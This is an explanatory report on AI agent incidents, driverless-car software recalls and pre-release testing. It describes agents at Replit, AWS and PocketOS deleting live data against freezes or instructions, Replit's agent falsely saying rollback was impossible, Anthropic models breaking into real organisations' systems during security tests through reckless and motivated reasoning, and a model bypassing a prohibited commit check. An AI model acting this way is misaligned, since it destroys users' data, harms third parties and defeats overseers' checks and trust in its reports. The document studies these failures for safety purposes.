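Conventional automation caused the AWS outage of October 2025, but in the incidents below an AI agent chose the harmful action itself, usually while trying to finish an ordinary task. The evidence for the deletions comes mostly from an upset customer or a company defending its product, whereas Anthropic has published a long analysis of its own models' break-ins.

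### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs applications from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, tried it in July 2025 and described the results on X. By the ninth day, his application had a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not to change anything without permission.

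The agent ran a database command despite the freeze, and the records disappeared. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had seen empty query results and panicked. If so, it wrongly believed there was no data to lose. The command could reach live data because development work and the live service shared one database, and the freeze didn't block it because it existed only as text in the conversation.

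The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one, and it worked. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

The statement about rollback may have been a lie, or it may have been a guess by a model that knew nothing about Replit's recovery system, like the false excuses that Sethi and colleagues recorded when a tool returned a blank. No full log of the model's reasoning seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which it was.

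### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour interruption hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers what they are spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make changes to the system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Nobody has published its reasoning, but the agent presumably did not foresee that customers would lose the service in the meantime.

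Amazon said that user error, not AI error, caused the outage. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have done the same with that role. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that no customer had contacted the company about the outage.

Staff quoted by the Financial Times put the blame elsewhere. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee said there had been at least two, but Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS.

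The two explanations are compatible. The permissions determined what the agent could delete, and the lack of supervision made a bad plan more likely to go ahead. Amazon's comparison shows that a person could also have deleted the environment, but one who knew that customers were using it would probably have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is a partial concession that supervision mattered.

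### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes) when it ran into a mismatch between credentials. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the cloud provider Railway.

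The volume held the live database, but the agent apparently treated it as belonging only to the staging environment. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

The agent made the request with a token, a long-lived digital key, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane and Railway agree that the token belonged to PocketOS and gave access to its Railway account. They disagree about why it could delete a database. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation or environment. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including a type that users can limit to a single environment, and that the one the agent used had access to the whole account.

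Each is partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes is limited to one type of operation, such as changing domains. He also concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions that software requested directly had no such delay.

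The next morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

The data could be recovered because Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both Crane and Railway had confirmed by 30 April that the data were restored. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement by then. The lasting harm was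 therefore several days of disruption, much less than Crane's post had suggested.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The answer is weak evidence because a language model composes it from the text in its context, which by then included the result of the deletion and an accusing question. The model could write "I guessed" whether or not it had considered the matter before acting. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* tells investigators to treat a model's answers as "artifacts, not testimony", and not to begin by asking the agent why it acted. The model's reasoning just before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post does not include it.

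The main rule that the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive git commands, which change the recorded history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them, and it did not mention databases. The agent itself extended the rule to cover the deletion, but only after the deletion had happened. A sensible programmer would have understood the rule's purpose, but its narrow wording was an ordinary defect in the instructions.

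Reports from 2026 describe two other losses, one of 48,000 files and one of a television season. Both are too poorly documented to reconstruct in this way. They are reasons to suspect that such deletions are not rare, but they add little to what is known about causes.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computer systems. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to retrieve hidden text from a simulated network. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines could reach the live internet. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's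 systems. Anthropic's models, by contrast, used a connection that was already open.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

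| Model and runs | Task | False belief | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application | A real company with almost the same name was part of the exercise | Copied several hundred rows of live data; in one run, deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Break into a fictional company | A real public software registry was part of a simulation | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The registry removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
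| Internal research model, one run | Retrieve the flag from a machine that had since switched off | Neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants | Entered one company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Retrieve the flag from a machine it had accidentally made unreachable | A stranger's machine was part of the exercise | Gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's information | The run used up its budget |

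The open connection let the models reach outside systems, and for these tests Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. None of the prompts listed which systems the models could attack. The harm continued after the runs because the affected organisations still had to learn of the break-ins and repair their systems.

Other ordinary defects contributed. The research model's target was set to switch off after 24 hours, and it did so in the middle of the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and used a command to end it, but the command failed because of a configuration error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. If the command had worked, the model would probably have stopped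 before reaching anyone else's machine.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The 141,006 are runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and most models with a solvable task had no reason to look for a way out, so this figure is not the rate at which a connected model breaks into real systems.

The figure was much higher in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The exercise was different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the institute gave the model internet access deliberately, so it is hard to blame Mythos 5's behaviour entirely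 on a wrong setting.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July report, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The models had been given false information about their environment and had kept to their assigned task, which was to attack systems. Such exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. Anthropic did criticize how far Mythos 5 had gone. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

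A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established to what extent the models had realized that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly ignored signs that it was.

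The September assessment examined those questions and withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic wrote that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It still found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with each other.

The assessment also suggests that the research model stopped partly by luck. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

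In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases beyond the four break-ins in which Claude overstepped on real systems. In some, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact.

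### Testing whether a model made a mistake

Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake from misalignment by what the AI system knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such cases, makes the same distinction and explains why it affects the remedy. If a confused model deletes something important, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough, but a model that intends to get around its overseers will also try to get around the filter.

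A bad action is weak evidence of bad intent. The essay describes ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing this once the instructions said clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over solving the problems. The ten cases were chosen to support the essay's point, so they do not show how often innocent explanations are right.

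A better method is to test what each explanation predicts. In the essay's example, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and commit its work. The check found many existing errors and blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, although the prompt prohibited bypassing it.

The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never said that another programmer need not fix the errors, which it should sometimes have said if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrow review more often after cheating, which would be expected of a model hiding its misconduct. They concluded that the shortcut was deliberate but found no substantial evidence that the model knew the developer would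 object. They also warned that a model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

Nobody seems to have published tests of this kind for Replit, Kiro or PocketOS. For PocketOS, an investigator could rerun the agent with the volume clearly labelled as the live database. If the agent left the volume alone, a false belief would be a good explanation for the original deletion. If it deleted the volume anyway, more accurate labels would not be much protection. Such a test requires a saved record of the conversation and files, and a way to simulate the outside services the agent used.

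### What Anthropic's models had been told

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents included the false statement that the model had no internet access, but no instruction to stay off the internet. If the model believed this statement, it had some reason to treat anything it could reach as simulated. Anthropic now asks testers to write such boundaries as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet", so that they still apply if the environment is set up wrongly.

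That change would have removed one excuse, but the deletion cases show that an instruction alone is unreliable. Replit's agent deleted data even though it had been told about the freeze. Mythos 5 also seems to respond to instructions mainly when they are recent. When Anthropic reminded it which systems were in scope just before a harmful action, it stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already started it.

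### What the models noticed

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding conversation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified a result as real only three times, about 1% of the total. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated and published it.

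Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By its 250th action, this had fallen to about 15%, although the model had since seen more evidence that it was on the real internet. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no operator would read the answer (27% compared with 13%).

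This is good evidence of biased reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model was lying. A long conversation that begins with the claim that everything is simulated could make each new result look simulated too. Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translation described the environment as real. However, the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

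Of the other models, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and it almost never checked. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not allowed. The research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It judged only 31% of the evidence from that period to be real, while separate copies judged 66% to be.

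### Whether correct information would have changed the outcome

The most useful evidence comes from reruns in which Anthropic restarted each model at an important point in its transcript, changed the information the model had, and counted what the model did next.

| Model | Information added or changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Acted outside the test in about 45% |
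| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88%, up from about 11%, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the target was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Continued to engage the real company's system in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Continued in 67% |
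| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Continued in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never continued |
| Research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Never backed off |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Always backed off |

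Opus 4.7 looks most like a system that made a careless mistake. It had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. Its mistake was about whether it had permission, and correcting that largely stopped the attack.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because strong hints changed what it wrote about its situation but had little effect on what it did. Only an unmistakable statement stopped it from using the real registry. A person who suspected that a target was real and carried on would be reckless, even without wanting to hurt anyone. This behaviour doesn't clearly fit as either a mistake or misalignment, because the model recognised that it might be doing harm but wasn't certain. Anthropic's decision to call recklessness a form of misalignment seems reasonable, since correct information didn't prevent the behaviour when it left some doubt.

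The research model falls somewhere in between. Anthropic also reran it with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This fits the earlier experiments in which agents admitted failure more often when they had an acceptable way to do so. When an agent has no such way to stop, an ordinary defect can lead it to look for something else to attack.

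The reruns have limits. They started from transcripts in which the model had often already behaved badly, which may have encouraged it to continue. In the longer reruns, another model simulated the outside systems' responses. Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

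Anthropic also investigated its own models, so an independent check matters. In September it signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation that could be extended. METR was to have wide access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published findings on the incidents. METR did publish a review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it covered a different document and relied only on what Anthropic had written there. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes described their review as fairly lightweight.

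Other METR work suggests that this kind of behavior occurs at more than one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done, which Anthropic did not find in its four incidents.

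### Defects in training that may cause misalignment

Even when a model's conduct was misaligned, the cause may have been an ordinary defect. Developers train agents by giving them tasks in simulated environments and rewarding success. If a task is broken and has no honest solution, the model may cheat to earn the reward, and training then makes cheating more likely.

During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Some defective environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

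To test the effects of training environments that allow cheating, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In later simulations, the model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go as far. This is fairly direct evidence that defects in training can produce misaligned behaviour, though these environments were much more concentrated than in normal training.

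The link to the actual incidents is weaker. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that its environment was simulated. Many of these episodes involved computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The environment was in fact simulated, but the same habit is dangerous when the model mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. The behaviour became less common as training continued, which suggests that the rewards were not steadily encouraging it.

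Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed too. The company had trained two versions, one of them with environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and the company released that one. It now considers leaving those environments out a mistake. In a comparison from the same midpoint of training, a version trained with a broader set of these environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

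Newer models behave better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, but they still often cause harm. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the harmful runs, the newer models also wrote that their environment was simulated, and this time they were correct. Anthropic has not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it cannot be sure that repairing the training environments has removed the bias.

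## Software defects in driverless cars

A driverless car acts physically, so one wrong action can injure somebody within a second. Its failures are better documented than the database deletions because, in the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe it in a public report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Most of the recent reports on driverless cars come from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and runs a large fleet of driverless taxis.

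### From sensor data to movement

A driverless car repeats the same steps many times a second. Perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects, and finds the car's position on a detailed map. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering and braking. Special routines handle unusual situations, such as the moments after a collision. A Waymo car can also send a question to a person in a remote office.

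A defect can enter at any of these steps, and the later steps may not catch it. If the prediction is wrong, the planning software will choose a path that would have been safe had the prediction been right. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study in which researchers injected errors into three functions: two kinds of object detection, and the software that locates the car. The study modelled the error rate of each function m as

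λₘ = λₘ⁰ + Σ λₘₙ

Here λₘ⁰ is the rate of the function's own errors, and each λₘₙ is the rate of errors caused by errors in another function n. This model fitted the results better than models that treated the functions as independent. A developer who tests each function only on correct input can therefore underestimate how often it will fail on the road.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

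On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and steered right, but still hit the pedestrian. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to stay put or pull over based partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But the software misclassified this impact as a side collision, and the car then began to pull over as if nobody were lying in front of it.

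All 950 copies of Cruise's driverless software had the defect. After about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need more than 750 years to drive 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that mileage, a fleet with Cruise's defect could have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks on average.

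Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was after the October collision. The company paused its driverless service and installed the update first on human-supervised test cars.

### Two collisions with one towed truck

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

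In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. The software apparently assumed that a towed vehicle follows in line behind the one towing it. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare. All 444 cars in the fleet had the same software, so any of them might have hit the pickup from that position, whereas two unrelated drivers would have been unlikely to make the same mistake within minutes of each other. Waymo updated the software between 20 December and 12 January.

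### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a change in the prediction software. Waymo's cars had a courtesy feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed its prediction method in August 2025. After that, the software sometimes misjudged a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the courtesy feature moved the car forward. The feature's designers had assumed that a car in a bus's way should always move, which is false when the bus is letting children off.

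The defect affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's monitoring recorded the earliest known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that made staying stopped for a school bus take priority over the courtesy feature.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, whose role was to correct the software's mistakes. The assistant answered "No", overriding the car's correct decision, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

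In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both statements can be true if most of the incidents happened in the winter or did not lead to citations.

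### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes Waymo cars standing still with their hazard lights on and blocking intersections. Waymo suspended service in the city until the following evening.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some of them waited in the road for an answer. The arrangement had worked as long as cars met broken lights one at a time. According to IoT Insider, Waymo said it had designed some of its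 processes for an early, smaller stage of deployment.

No single safe state suits a driverless car in every emergency. Staying still would have been right after the Cruise collision, but it made traffic worse when Waymo's cars did it during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo also announced an update to give its whole fleet, then roughly 3,000 cars, more information about regional power cuts.

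Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could cut power and mobile connections and damage roads at once, just when ambulances and fire engines need clear streets.

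### Floods and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's next recall, in May 2026, covered 3,791 vehicles. On faster roads, the cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent repair when it filed the report. As an interim measure, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps.

Waymo's problem with cars entering closed parts of freeways has been harder to fix. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

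NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave higher priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June Waymo had updated the software in all of them to recognise construction zones better, give the zones more weight and slow down when the car might be in one.

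*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says that none of these eleven incidents caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety.

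The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and includes a newer generation of the software. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, a crude measure that works whether or not a car recognises the cones. On the same day, Waymo issued another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a defect it had already repaired with an update.

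### How a recall by software update works

In a conventional recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them remotely within days or weeks. It finished updating them 35 days before it filed the recall report on the towed truck, and 23 days before it filed the one on school buses. When the repair comes before the recall, the recall mainly puts the defect, its cause and the remedy on public record, where NHTSA and others can check whether the remedy worked.

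Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve software before a company installs it. The agency mostly investigates after something has gone wrong. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the school-bus investigation began with a media report of one incident. NHTSA judged from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been others, and sent the company formal questions. It also asked whether Waymo had developed a software fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused a request from Texas to suspend service around schools.

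NHTSA also checks recall reports. It told Waymo to file an amended report on flooded roads because the original contained no permanent remedy. If a problem continues after a repair, the agency can open a recall query, as it did with the school buses.

All this depends on somebody noticing the failure. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo reported one in January 2026, when one of its cars struck a child near a school. But when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report. Austin's school district could document 19 violations partly because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Five of these came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Most failures on the road are not independently recorded in this way. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law,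 published a commentary arguing that Waymo should disclose far more about its failures, and the Austin case supports this.

### Failures per mile

A count of failures means little without the distance driven. Pan and colleagues show this with 479 disengagements, occasions on which a test car left autonomous mode, that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

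expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

The value of α sets the company's starting rate per mile, and exp(β) is the factor by which that rate changes each month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Clearly different from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
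| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's.

The last column depends on how unevenly the events were spread over time. The simplest model, a Poisson model, assumes that events occur independently, so monthly counts vary only as much as chance would produce. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much (a ratio φ of 2.03). Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the uncertainty of Waymo's trend by √2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016, which made the apparent improvement (β = −0.021) too uncertain to count as one. They suggest that changes in routes or in the fleet could explain the extra variation. A software release with a shared defect could also explain it, since it would cause many events in one month and few in the next.

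Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because a human driver may take over unnecessarily or fail to take over when needed. Pan and colleagues warn against combining disengagements with crashes. Cruise's falling disengagement rate in 2018 and 2019 did not show how its cars would behave after hitting a pedestrian.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Crash comparisons favour driverless cars, at least Waymo's. Rivers notes that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), it also claimed twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Even if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have 90% fewer serious crashes.

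People also drove badly in some of the situations that led to recalls. Five human-driven cars passed the same stopped school bus in Austin on the morning when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

These figures call for caution, partly because they come from Waymo itself. The comparison also depends on matching the roads and conditions, because Waymo can withdraw its cars from freeways or flooded areas while people go on driving there. Deaths are too rare to compare firmly without a great many miles. Human drivers in the United States cause a little more than one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars reached that total distance only in July 2025. Crash rates also leave out blocked intersections and illegally passed school buses.

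A crash rate also describes only the software versions that drove the miles counted. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus defect into a fleet with a good record, and the earlier crash data could not have predicted it. The evidence probably shows that Waymo's cars have had fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on the roads they use, but it is much weaker evidence about how safe the next release will be.

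### Safer on average, with a shared defect

Suppose a city has 4,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in the road on any given day. If the cars stall independently, residents would hardly notice, because about four cars would stall on a typical day and more than twelve would stall on the same day only about once in ten years.

Now suppose that the cars never stall separately, but that on one day in 1,000 something triggers a shared defect and all 4,000 stall together. The average is still four stalls a day, and the rate per mile is the same. But about once every three years the whole fleet blocks the streets, perhaps during the emergency that triggered the defect. This is the common-cause problem again, and adding cars with the same software makes it worse. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls grew from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026.

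Shared software also lets a company correct a defect across its whole fleet. Once Waymo understood the towed-truck defect, it corrected every car in about three weeks, whereas nobody can correct a bad habit in every human driver. This makes a large fleet safer over time if the company finds defects while they are causing only minor collisions and its repairs work. The repeated freeway incidents show that repairs sometimes fail. A city deciding whether to admit such a fleet therefore needs to know how many cars could fail at once and how quickly people could clear them from the road, as well as the number of crashes per mile.

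## Testing before release and what it can prove

A good record with one version of an agent is weak evidence that the next will work well, so developers test each new version before they release it. Their methods range from checking one function to running the whole agent on real requests without letting it act. The more realistic methods find defects that simpler ones miss, but they cost more and make failures harder to trace.

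### Single components

The simplest test, a unit test, runs one piece of the harness on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. It takes a fraction of a second, needs no model and normally gives the same result every time. A unit test would have caught the bug in which a harness passed words between backticks to the command shell, but only if someone had included backticks in the test input.

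Developers need less foresight if they generate test inputs automatically. In property-based testing, the developer states a rule, such as "the description that comes out matches the text that went in", and a program checks it on thousands of generated texts. Fuzzing, which needs even less preparation, runs software on random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Repeating a test also helps. The Therac-25 could skip a safety check on every 256th pass through its set-up routine, so a test with one pass would almost certainly have missed the defect, but a thousand passes could have exposed it.

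Component tests miss defects that arise between components. Every automated test of Wu's personal assistant was passing on the night the assistant reported a crisis that did not exist. Component tests also miss most wrong settings. In the online shop, the code that reads the settings file worked, but the file contained the wrong address.

### Recorded and simulated services

To test the parts together, a developer can replace the outside services with stand-ins. The easiest kind to build returns replies recorded from the real service. Testing with it shows whether a change to the harness has broken something that used to work. But an agent may make a request that has no recorded reply, and the recordings become outdated when the provider changes its format.

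A simulated service keeps its own data and can answer new requests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a simulated airline from the τ-bench test, in which an agent handles customers' requests to change or cancel bookings. The test compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one, so an agent cannot pass by merely claiming to have changed a booking. But it can pass if it changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity, so the researchers also had a language model search the logs for broken rules.

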